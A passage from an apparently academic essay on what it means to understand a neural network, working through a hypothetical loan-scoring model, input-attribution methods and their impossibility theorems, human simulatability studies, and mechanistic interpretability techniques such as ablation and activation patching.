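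Some of Páez's reasons are stronger than others. He seems right that a network's formula is not a law in Hempel's sense, because a list of weights records particular facts about one custom-made object. He also points out that all four accounts explain single events, so none covers the behaviour of a network as a whole. He is less convincing when he argues that nobody can verify the values in the hidden layers because many settings of the weights would perform equally well. Whoever trained the network can read the one setting it has. He objects to the causal accounts because a network is a mathematical structure in which no physical quantity passes from node to node. But researchers delete parts of networks and watch the outputs change, and Páez himself says that a theory that defines causes as the things outcomes depend on would suit networks better than the theories Erasmus and colleagues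 chose.

Erasmus and colleagues could accept his remaining argument, that nobody can make sense of the weights in terms of the inputs, because it is about understanding. Both sides agree that more detail can leave people understanding less, so for the recognition test their dispute is largely about how to use the word "explanation".

Páez would rather drop the word and ask whether people understand the system, which they show by using it successfully. They might predict what it would do in other circumstances, repair it, improve it, profit from it or game it. He thinks the best aids are surrogate models, which are simple models M built to imitate a network f, so that M(x) ≈ f(x). One example is a decision tree for diabetes risk, a branching series of questions about a patient. A doctor can follow a different branch to see what the tree, though not necessarily the network, would have predicted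 for a different patient. Páez accepts that surrogates are false descriptions of the network and holds that they need only be true enough for the user's purposes. This works as long as the tree and the network agree about the patients the doctor has in mind.

Success alone is a weak sign of understanding. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, use the history of scurvy as an example. The naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons could cure the disease, and the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration from 1797. But for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained essentially all of these failures. Until then, the navy had used lemons with considerable success but could not predict when they would stop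 working. An engineer who improves a network by training it on more data may be in the same position. For Páez's proposal to work, the recognition test must pick out the kinds of success that depend on foresight.

### Audience, language and purpose

For de Regt, the context C in CIT₁ is mainly a community of scientists with certain skills. The people who deal with a network are more varied. Merry and colleagues define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. They call a model explainable if it has an explanation that is accurate, makes sense to its audience and achieves its purpose.

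A person can understand a claim without evaluating the evidence for it. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by keeping the heart from racing, and leave the clinical trials to a pharmacologist. Likewise, someone can reason from the claim that part of a model produces a U-shaped curve while a specialist checks that claim, either by deriving the curve or by removing the part and seeing whether the curve disappears.

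Fixing the audience and purpose helps with the two decisions that CIT₁ leaves open for networks. The purpose largely determines which consequences are characteristic, because the characteristic ones are those that someone with that purpose would act on. The audience determines how much working out counts as exact calculation, since an accountant can do at a glance what someone else needs a calculator for. Whether the audience actually recognises the consequences is still a factual question. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) makes the general point that displaying information about a model does not establish that the recipient has understood it.

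### One refused loan

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the roles people play around a machine learning system. In one of its scenarios, a lender uses such a system to judge loan applications. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score. Staff of a financial regulator or ombudsman may examine the system, and its creators want to make it work better.

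To see what each must recognise, imagine a lender whose network gives every applicant a risk score and refuses anyone who scores above 4. Researchers find that one part of the network computes the applicant's debts divided by yearly income, r. Another counts the payments missed in the past two years, m. The later layers combine them into a score close to

10r(1 + m)

A real network would probably be less tidy. Tomas earns 30,000 a year, owes 12,000 and has missed one payment, so r = 0.4 and m = 1. His score is 8, and the lender refuses him.

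| Who | Purpose | Language | What they must recognise without running the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomas | To decide what to change, or whether to object | A few sentences about his own case | Owing less would lower his score. So would waiting until the missed payment is more than two years old. A new job at the same salary would not. |
| An auditor | To find unfair or unlawful treatment | What each part does and how the parts combine, with the test results | People on low incomes reach the limit with smaller debts. A missed payment costs most to those who already owe a lot. Changing only an applicant's postcode should change nothing. |
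| An engineer | To find faults and repair them | The formula and the location of each part in the network | Someone with no debts scores zero however many payments they have missed. Entering monthly incomes as yearly ones would multiply scores by twelve. |

It would be enough to tell Tomas, without giving him the formula, that his score is twice the limit, that it is proportional to his debts, and that the missed payment doubles it. He could then see that halving his debts would get him the loan. He could not work this out from an explanation that only named the two parts. The rule 10r + 4m uses the same parts and also gives him a score of 8, but under that rule halving his debts lowers his score only to 6, and he would have to pay off everything to reach 4.

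The auditor's last item differs from the rest because it can show that the account of the network is incomplete. If the postcode does change the score, the auditor can recognize the gap only by knowing that the account rules out such a change. The engineer's first item looks like a fault in the network, since a person who never pays on time is a poor risk even without debts. Someone who understood the multiplication could spot this in seconds, while someone with just the weights and a computer might never think to try that case.

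### The parallel with machines

*Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) adapts de Regt's account of intelligible theories to artefacts. An artefact is intelligible to someone, in a context, if that person can recognise the qualitatively characteristic consequences of operating it without operating it. In the paper's main example, an MRI scanner, a radiologist can anticipate how changing the magnetic fields and radio pulses will change the images without running every possible scan.

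For a network, "without operating it" is a useful replacement for "without exact calculation". An engineer who answers every question by running the program again would fail this test, but someone who does easy sums could still pass. The condition should also exclude repeating the network's arithmetic by hand.

Their companion paper, *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025), distinguishes between operating an artefact, designing one and finding new uses for one. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. Each activity has its own what-if questions. An operator should know what happens if conditions change, a designer should know what happens if the parts change, and an innovator should know whether the artefact would suit a different aim. In the loan example, the lender's staff operate the network and the engineer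 designs it. A manager who wonders whether it would work for mortgages is an innovator, and needs to know that it was built around two years of missed payments, which may be of little use in judging a thirty-year debt.

The parallel does not extend to design. According to de Jong and De Haro, successful design always demonstrates technological understanding, because designers must know how the structure of the artefact produces the effect they want. The designers of a scanner chose its magnets for a reason, but people who train a network can succeed without knowing how the resulting weights produce the answers. They understand how to make the network, but may be no better than its operators at predicting what it will do. De Jong and De Haro limit their account to physical artefacts and say it would need some adaptation for software. Adapting it to trained networks would require dropping the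 claim that successful design always demonstrates understanding.

### Skills that take time

An artefact can become intelligible without changing. Wilkenfeld (2015), in *MUDdy understanding*, observes that a theory generally gets easier to manipulate as people become familiar with it. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that visualising data can also make a model more intelligible, and a good drawing of a circuit might do the same for a network. An explanation that fails the recognition test today might therefore pass in five years with the same network and the same diagram, once there are better displays and people who have practised reading them. For this reason, test results should include the date of the test.

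But networks may not last long enough for people to get used to them. Astronomers had about fourteen centuries to get used to Ptolemy's system of the planets. A lender that retrains its network every year gives its auditors only a year before the weights change. The new network may still compute the ratio of debts to income, but the auditors have to check, and they may find that missed payments now affect the score differently. Skill in reading the old circuit could even mislead an auditor who assumes that nothing has changed.

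General knowledge is more likely to stay useful when a network is replaced. Someone who has learned what attention does, or how to test whether a part matters, can use that on the next model. But the general hypotheses predicted the least about any particular network, and the circuit accounts, which predicted more, are the most likely to become outdated. The size of this problem depends on how much successive networks have in common, and a shared method of finding and drawing circuits would reduce it.

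Groups can also lose skills. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that no individual holds scientific understanding alone and that understanding lasts only if people pass it on. If the only employee at a lender who can read circuits resigns, the lender's network becomes less intelligible to it, even though its files are the same as before.

### Who may choose the context

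If the standard depends on audience and purpose, whoever chooses them can make the test easy. The lender could choose applicants as the audience and reassurance as the purpose. "We considered your debts and your payment history" is accurate, everybody can follow it, and many applicants may find it reassuring. It meets all three of Merry and colleagues' conditions but gives Tomas almost nothing he could act on. The lender could also publish the formula and claim that the network is intelligible to engineers. That would be true, but the formula wouldn't help Tomas.

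The choice of audience also affects what evidence is needed. Merry and colleagues require that the intended audience accept the method of checking as adequate, and they compare this to peer review, where each field has its own standards. But reviewers, unlike loan applicants, are usually trained to find mistakes.

De Regt answers the charge of relativism by saying that whether a given group passes is a matter of fact. That doesn't help here, because the complaint is about who picked the group. De Jong and De Haro partly fix this by tying the required level of understanding to the role and goal of a typical person in that position. A typical refused applicant wants to know what would change the decision, even if the lender would prefer them to want something else. This suggests that, before the lender writes an explanation, the people who will rely on it, or a regulator acting for them, should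 get to list the consequences they need to recognise.

This won't remove every conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. The same explanation that helps an honest applicant could lead Tomas to move half his debt into his brother's name for a month. A regulator might reasonably let the lender withhold some details. The lender should then say that its explanation falls short of what applicants need, rather than redefine the need.

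### Scoring accuracy and intelligibility apart

Even when the context is chosen fairly, it can be unclear how to judge an explanation that is easy to reason with but only roughly right. Wilkenfeld proposes evaluating understanding on at least two independent scales. The first is how accurately it represents the world. The second is intelligibility, which he defines more broadly than de Regt does, as whatever a person can do or correctly infer as a result of the understanding. How much each counts depends on the context. He thinks intelligibility should dominate for someone building a bridge, while accuracy matters more to the author of a physics textbook.

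Wilkenfeld uses astronomy to argue against relying on ability alone. When Copernicus first put the sun at the centre, his system predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's did, and astronomers of the time could do little else with either system. If understanding depended only on what people can do with a theory, Ptolemy's followers would have understood better than Copernicus's why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, which Wilkenfeld finds hard to believe. He also imagines priests who read the future from animal livers by elaborate rules and, purely by luck, are always right about where Venus will appear. They could be very skilled with their theory, but it would be a poor basis for understanding Venus.

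Wilkenfeld gives no formula. The simplest would be a weighted average, in which an explanation with accuracy A and intelligibility I, each between 0 and 1, scores

wA + (1 − w)I

and the context fixes w. Suppose that a detailed circuit diagram has A = 0.9 and I = 0.3 for some audience, and a short list of rules has A = 0.6 and I = 0.9. The diagram scores 0.3 + 0.6w and the rules 0.9 − 0.3w, so the diagram is better only if w is above two thirds. An auditor deciding whether to ban the network might well set it there. A clerk who answers routine enquiries probably wouldn't.

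The problem with an average is that enough of one quality makes up for having none of the other. The priests, who have perfect skill but no accuracy about causes, would score 1 − w. CUP avoids this by making an intelligible basis and empirical adequacy separate requirements. It would be sensible to set a minimum for each and apply weights that depend on context only once both minimums are met. Boge and Mosig argue that explanations of AI used in high-stakes settings such as medicine should meet the same stringent conditions as scientific explanations, which amounts to a high minimum for accuracy.

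A simple explanation for a non-expert still has to be accurate about the few things that person will act on. If Tomas pays off half his debts because an explanation wrongly described an additive rule as multiplicative, he has spent 6,000 and still has no loan.

### Measuring understanding by what people can do

Once the consequences are listed, we can test people on them. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) propose to measure understanding entirely by abilities, on the grounds that teachers mark exams without inspecting students' brains. They distinguish three levels. At the lowest, a person has the relevant information and can answer what-questions, such as which variables the network receives. At the next, the person can explain, and so can answer why-questions, such as why the network refused Tomas and accepted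 his neighbour. At the highest, the person can say what would have happened in other circumstances. The more such questions people answer correctly, and the wider the range, the better they understand.

De Regt co-wrote the proposal, which recasts his recognition test as this highest level. The proposal drops the requirement to manage without exact calculation, which matters for networks, and lets people look things up in databases or on the internet. A benchmark for networks would have to stop people from running the network to get their answers, and perhaps set a time limit.

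In another respect, it is easier to test someone's understanding of a network than of most natural systems. An examiner can check a prediction about a different application by running the network, whereas scientists checking a prediction about a different climate need a model that may itself be wrong. Interpretability researchers use the word "simulatability" for how well someone with an explanation can predict a model's outputs on new inputs.

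The choice of questions matters because, if the lender accepts nine applicants in ten, a person who always answers "accepted" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the network. It would be better to ask which way a score moves when one thing changes, and better still to ask questions on which rival accounts disagree. For example, people who think the network adds and people who think it multiplies will disagree about whether Tomas gets his loan after halving his debts. Asking whether he gets it once the missed payment is too old to count wouldn't separate them, since both rules then give him 4. This is close to Boge and Mosig's demand that explanations of AI be testable in the way scientific explanations are.

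Krenn and colleagues suggest a test with a teacher, who may be a machine, and a human student and referee. The teacher explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to the student, and the referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations in a range of contexts, the teacher counts as having understood the theory. The idea is that anyone who truly understands something can teach it to someone else. For a network, the teacher could be the researcher who found the circuit and the student an auditor. But a researcher who had taught the auditor a mistake would also pass, since both would give the same wrong answers equally well, so here too the referee should be able to run the network.

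Barman and colleagues have so far offered a framework and guidelines, but not a finished set of questions. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, de Regt and his collaborators have begun to investigate whether a common benchmark for humans and machines is possible.

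## Explanations that score the inputs

An input attribution would give each entry in Tomas's loan application a score for how much it contributed to his refusal. A person can follow these scores without knowing what attention does or how to read a circuit, but may still be unable to predict what the network would do with a slightly different application. Researchers have studied this problem with both theorems and experiments.

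### Three ways to compute a score

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings when some players are worth more together than apart. To apply it to a network, treat the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings. The Shapley score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. There are n inputs in total and |S| of them in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. An exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1. The term v(S) is the network's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have values from a baseline, such as a blank application.

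The second bracket is the difference that input i makes once the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket weights that difference by the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when the inputs are switched from baseline to actual values one at a time in random order. The score φᵢ is therefore the average difference that input i makes over all possible orders.

Tomas's risk score is 10r(1 + m) = 8, where r is his debts of 12,000 divided by his income of 30,000 and m is his one missed payment. The baseline is someone with the same income, no debts and no missed payments, whose risk score is 0. Adding the debts first raises the score from 0 to 4, and adding the missed payment then raises it to 8. In the other order, the missed payment changes nothing and the debts raise the score from 0 to 8. Averaging each input's effect over the two orders gives (4 + 8)/2 = 6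 for the debts and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for the missed payment. His income gets 0 because it is the same as in the baseline.

Thirty inputs can form more than a billion sets, so SHAP, a popular program from 2017, estimates the scores from a sample of those sets. It normally uses the training data as its baseline and averages over many examples.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes altered copies of the input and records the network's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to these outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as the scores.

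Gradient saliency scores each input by the slope of the output, which is how fast the output changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For a photograph, the slopes for all the pixels make a heatmap called a saliency map. For Tomas, the slope for debts is 10(1 + m)/30,000, so each 1,000 he repays lowers his risk score by about 0.67. Each extra 1,000 of income would lower it by about 0.27 at first. Integrated Gradients averages each input's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the input's change from its baseline value.

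### AND and OR

A much smaller network shows what a correct set of scores can leave out. It has two yes/no inputs and computes either AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are on, or OR, which outputs 1 if at least one is on.

| Inputs that are on | Output under AND | Output under OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are on, so the output is 1 under either rule, and the baseline has both off. With two inputs, the weights in Shapley's formula are both ½. Under AND, turning on an input changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Under OR, these changes are 1 and 0, so the score is also 0.5.

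Switching off one input changes the output to 0 under AND but leaves it at 1 under OR. Few consequences are more characteristic of either rule, yet a reader who has only the scores cannot tell which to expect, even though the scores are correct and the reader may understand perfectly what they mean. An explanation that fails the recognition test isn't necessarily unintelligible, but here practice cannot help the reader tell the rules apart, because both produce the same scores.

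LIME also gives each input 0.5 if it weights all four combinations equally. If it gives the combinations nearest the original input much more weight than the case with both inputs off, its scores move towards 1 for AND and 0 for OR. LIME can therefore separate the rules, but the reader would have to know how it weighted the combinations. Adding a score for the pair, v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), would also separate them, because it is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. But 30 inputs form 435 pairs, and larger groups can interact as well, so the list of scores soon becomes hard to read.

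Tomas's scores would mislead him for a similar reason. If he reads the 2 beside his missed payment as the amount his risk score would fall without it, he will expect a risk score of 6, and another refusal, once the payment is too old to count. His risk score would in fact be 4, and the lender would accept him. He might also conclude from the 0 beside his income that a better-paid job wouldn't help, although doubling his income would halve his risk score. The slopes would be more useful to him, because they show that income matters and because the slope for debts holds for a repayment of any size, since this network's output is proportional to debts.

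### What the impossibility theorems show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in these examples is general for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the output for the given input minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any network that just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

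The theorem also needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which it nearly always does, and the networks must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but models that can only add up weighted inputs are not, and most attribution methods are accurate for those models.

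The proof depends on how the networks behave far from the input. Two networks that depend on income alone can both give 8 at Tomas's exact income, even though near it one network's output rises with income and the other's falls. Further away, their outputs can take any values, so one can choose both networks to average 5 over the baseline applicants. A complete method must then assign scores that sum to 8 − 5 = 3 for each network, and linearity ensures that income gets all of it. The scores match, although Tomas wants to know how a small change in income would affect the output, and the answer is opposite for the two networks. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can build such a pair for any two kinds of local behaviour.

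They state the result in the language of statistical tests. Suppose a user looks at a score and decides whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Let specificity be the user's chance of being right about the rising network that suits them worst, and sensitivity the same for the falling networks. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always answers "rises" gets 1 and 0.

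The theorem covers two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, where a person such as Tomas wants to know whether to raise or lower an input to get a better result. The other is checking whether the output depends on something the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A low score doesn't prove that the output is unaffected. When Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study which patients cancer trials should admit, they took values near zero to mean that an admission rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this inference is not valid in general.

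A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attribution misleads people about trained networks. To measure this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested the methods on both tasks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. The researchers conjecture that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, which makes a slope a better guide to what happens a little further away. They also proved that, for a small enough change, the slope always gives the right answer about sensitivity, while complete and linear methods can still fail.

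Shapley attributions are easy to read largely because of completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to a total. People know what to do with a list of numbers like that. But the total compares Tomas with the baseline, and he is asking about applications close to his own. Requiring the scores to add up to this total makes them sensitive to applicants quite unlike him.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on altered inputs. One of their examples is a watermark covering ten pixels. As long as the network's output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of networks whose output shifts by more than 1% when those pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. This answers the question reliably, but the person doing it is operating the network, so their success wouldn't show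 that they understood it.

### Asking people to predict the model

The theorems concern what anyone could infer from scores alone. People also see examples and use what they know about wine or loans, so experiments are needed to find out how well they do. Experiments on simulatability take two main forms. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they start from a case they have seen and either predict the effect of a change or look for a change that would alter the output. This is close to the recognition test, except that people usually have time to do some arithmetic.

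*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard design with three phases. Participants learn what the task is, study examples together with the model's outputs and explanations, and then predict the outputs for new examples. The new examples come without explanations because an explanation of an output can reveal the output.

The early results were modest. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps improved people's predictions of an image classifier, but only to 60.7% accuracy. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on text and tables and found clear benefits in very few cases, one of which was LIME on tables. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*,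 tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios, and the benefit varied widely between scenarios. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 experiments on saliency maps. It found some benefits, but experiments with no effect were more common, and in several the maps made people perform worse.

In a recent study, people's predictions of a model's choices depended heavily on whether they could still see the scores. For *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recruited 335 people online to predict which of two labels a model would choose from five inputs. One model was a neural network that judged wines. The other two combined many decision trees, one to sort people by income and the other to sort patches of forest by type. Some participants trained on cases with signed scores, shown as coloured bars pointing towards one label or the other, and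 then took tests both with and without the bars. Others never saw scores.

| Model | Correct with scores in view | Correct after the scores were removed | Correct if never shown scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 86% | 80% | 68% |
| Forest | 95% | 57% | 58% |
| Wine (neural network) | 84% | 67% | 61% |

People did very well when they could see the scores, but this is weak evidence that they understood the models. The researchers had earlier asked 20 students to think aloud while doing the task, and everyone who saw signed scores ended up adding the bars on each side and choosing the side with the longer total. This is a sensible way to read an attribution, but it recovers the answer from numbers that the software had computed from that answer.

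People lost most of the advantage once the scores were removed. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe a general trend of lasting benefit from training with scores, but their statistical comparisons show no significant difference, for any of the three models, between people trained on signed scores and people who had never seen any. The 12-point gap for the income model may be real, but there was no gap for the forest model. The clearest lasting benefit was on the wine model, from simpler bars that showed how important each input was but not the direction of its effect. People trained with those bars scored 69%, compared with 61% for people trained without explanations.

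In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used explanations that showed where to look but not what to conclude, so they didn't leak the answer. The 200 participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether an imaginary AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that stretch. The rest of the curve had bumps of about the same size, so the stretch was hard to find without the heatmap.

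With completely accurate heatmaps, participants predicted 69% of test cases correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They were split between those who did very well and those who stayed near chance. Only 14 of the 51 people in this group could describe the pattern the AI was using. Of the 23 who predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly, nine described the wrong pattern and two reported none. These eleven may have learned how to use the heatmap without being able to say why it worked.

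When the highlighted stretch overlapped the right one by only 70%, accuracy fell to 54%, yet 40% of the participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The study had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell from it how much accurate heatmaps helped. The imaginary AI followed a single rule and was far simpler than most networks, which if anything makes it more striking that so many people failed.

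Tomas needs to find a change that would reverse a decision, which is harder than predicting a decision. In *Rules or Weights?*, a companion study, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to do both for neural networks that judged wines and mushrooms. Some people had a list of weights and others had a small decision tree, each a simplified copy of the whole network. People use the weights much as they use an input attribution, though the weights are not quite one because they are the same for every case. Participants who tried to reverse the wine network's output by changing one input succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree.

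While the explanations were in view, people predicted the mushroom network's output better with trees (79% correct) than with weights (66%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the mushroom data being less linear, meaning that the effects of the inputs don't simply add up. This agrees with the theorems, which don't apply to a model that only adds up the effects of its inputs, and with the better results for slopes on tables. Scores seem to help people most when the network is close to such a model.

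Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used one to predict how three others would answer questions about a passage of text, based on each model's answer to a different question. Telling the predictor which sentence had most influenced that earlier answer raised the rate of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the most influential word hardly changed it. A single word may be too small a piece of the input to help predict the next answer.

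Such results don't transfer easily to people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that on several datasets a language model could match more than 70% of a classifier's outputs when it knew only the task and the class names. Attributions and other explanations added little. The language model was probably classifying the inputs itself, as a person who knows wine might guess the right label without learning anything about the network.

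### What attribution is good for

Attribution has the advantages that it takes little computation, applies widely, and doesn't require anyone to find a circuit first. Computing a slope for every input takes about one extra pass through the network. LIME and SHAP have to run the model many times, but they don't need access to its internals, so an auditor can use them on any kind of model, even one whose weights the lender keeps secret.

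*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that such explanations can be legitimate tools in science even though they only approximate the model, provided that scientists treat the findings as hypotheses and test them. Will Fleisher similarly defends them as idealisations. Oh accepts that the criticisms of attribution are serious, and is mainly concerned with what scientists learn about nature. A biologist can follow up a gene's high score in the laboratory, where it doesn't matter much whether the score described the network well. That is a good reason to compute the scores, but it doesn't show that the biologist understands the network.

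The most persuasive use of these scores is to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern small changes near the input. Suppose an employer scores April's application against a baseline that is identical except for the name. If the network ignored names, every difference in Shapley's formula for the name would be zero, and so would the score. A nonzero score therefore proves that the name affects the output in at least one combination of inputs, provided the software calculates the score exactly and fills in missing inputs straight from the baseline. Some versions of SHAP instead fill them in with values that usually accompany the remaining inputs, and can give a high score to an input that the network ignores.

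A Shapley score of zero for April's name doesn't prove that the network ignores it. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. When both are on, the output is 0 and both inputs score 0, even though switching off either one would change the output to 1.

People may also overlook what the scores reveal. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance*, saliency maps didn't always enable people to recognise whether an AI had used the features it was supposed to use, and they led people to agree with the AI even when it was wrong. A bright patch on an X-ray is much easier to explain away near the lungs than on a watermark in the corner. Attribution is probably best used here to list features the model may be relying on. The auditor can then remove the watermark or change the name, and see whether the output changes.

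Attribution therefore suits an auditor who needs to decide what to test next. It also suits anyone who has good reason to think that the network roughly adds up its inputs. In that case, if the baseline has no missed payments, the score for Tomas's missed payment would be close to what he would save without it, and he could predict the result in his head.

Shapley scores are the wrong explanation of the network that actually refused him, because he most needs to know how debts and missed payments combine. They help the engineer even less. For someone with no debts and many missed payments, an attribution measured from the same baseline gives every input a score of 0, which hides the fault the engineer should find. The engineer needs to know that the network multiplies the two inputs to see that anything is wrong.

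## Circuits in small networks

Finding out that the lender's network multiplies requires locating the part that divides debts by income, the part that counts missed payments, and the place where later layers combine the two. Philosophers call this kind of explanation mechanistic. It identifies a system's parts, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. Researchers can test its causal implications by interfering with a part. If one part counts missed payments, fixing its output at zero should give every applicant the score they would have had with no missed payments.

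### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Model-level explanations concern the network itself, not a larger product built around it, such as a chatbot that can also search the web. Ontic explanations refer only to parts that really exist in the network. Páez's surrogate decision tree for diabetes risk is not ontic, because the network contains no such tree. Causal-mechanistic explanations follow the process from input to output without unexplained gaps, and falsifiable explanations could be shown wrong by an experiment.

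Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. A network that computes 10r(1 + m) and one that computes 10r + 10rm give every applicant the same score, but a correct account of the first would be explanatorily unfaithful to the second. These criteria don't determine how much detail an explanation should include. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use it for, which fits de Regt's view well.

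Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that circuit analysis is worth the extra effort over input attributions because safety depends on how a network will respond to untried inputs, and there are far too many of these to test. Researchers in explainable AI usually choose a method to suit one user and one occasion, which Kästner and Crook call a divide-and-conquer strategy. Each method picks up one kind of information, much as an EEG picks up electrical activity but not the structure of the brain. The results remain unconnected, so even a large number of them may not show how the system works as a whole.

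Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. An attribution would highlight the label without explaining why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict the mistake.

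Kästner and Crook's main case is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced it through five layers and about 50,000 weights. Early neurons detect short edges, later ones assemble these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones assemble those into curves. The team used artificial images to rule out that the neurons recognised only particular curved objects. They then built a copy by setting the weights by hand according to their account. The copy responded to images much as the original did, which it probably would not have done if the account were wrong.

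The case supports the claim that coordinated work reveals organisation that separate methods miss. It gives weaker support to the claim about whole systems, because it covers only one ability in the early layers of one network. To the worry that large networks are hard to decompose in this way, Kästner and Crook reply that this is a matter of degree and that researchers have to try it to find out. They also concede that the work is slow and expensive, and may be justified only where the stakes are high. So far, researchers have come closest to understanding whole networks when the networks were small enough to take apart completely.

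### Switching parts off and swapping their outputs

The simplest causal test is ablation. Researchers run the network on many inputs and record its performance. They then run it again with the output of one part held at a fixed value, let the later layers compute from that value as usual, and compare the results. If performance drops sharply, the network needed that part.

The fixed value is often zero, but zero can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11. Later layers may depend on its being about 10, so setting it to 0 would disrupt them even if the variation between 9 and 11 carried no information. Mean ablation avoids this by using the part's average output over some set of inputs, which removes only what varies across those inputs.

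Ablation shows that a part matters but not what information it carries. Researchers use activation patching to find that out. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". A second version, in which Mary gives the drink, should end with "John".

1. Run the model on the second sentence and store the output of every part.
2. Run it on the first sentence and note how strongly it favours "Mary".
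3. Run it on the first sentence again, but replace the output of one part with the stored output from the second.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and see whether the answer moves towards "John".

If the answer changes, that part carries information about who is giving the drink. In a refinement called path patching, the swapped output reaches only certain later parts, while the rest of the model receives the original. This shows which parts influence one another directly.

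### Adding numbers on a circle

The most closely studied circuit does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right. The researchers then worked out what it had learned from its weights and activations.

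The network turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go once round a circle in equal steps. With k = 14 each step is 14 times as long, so they go round 14 times. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It adds the angles for a and b by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

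cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score by turning back through the angle wc:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

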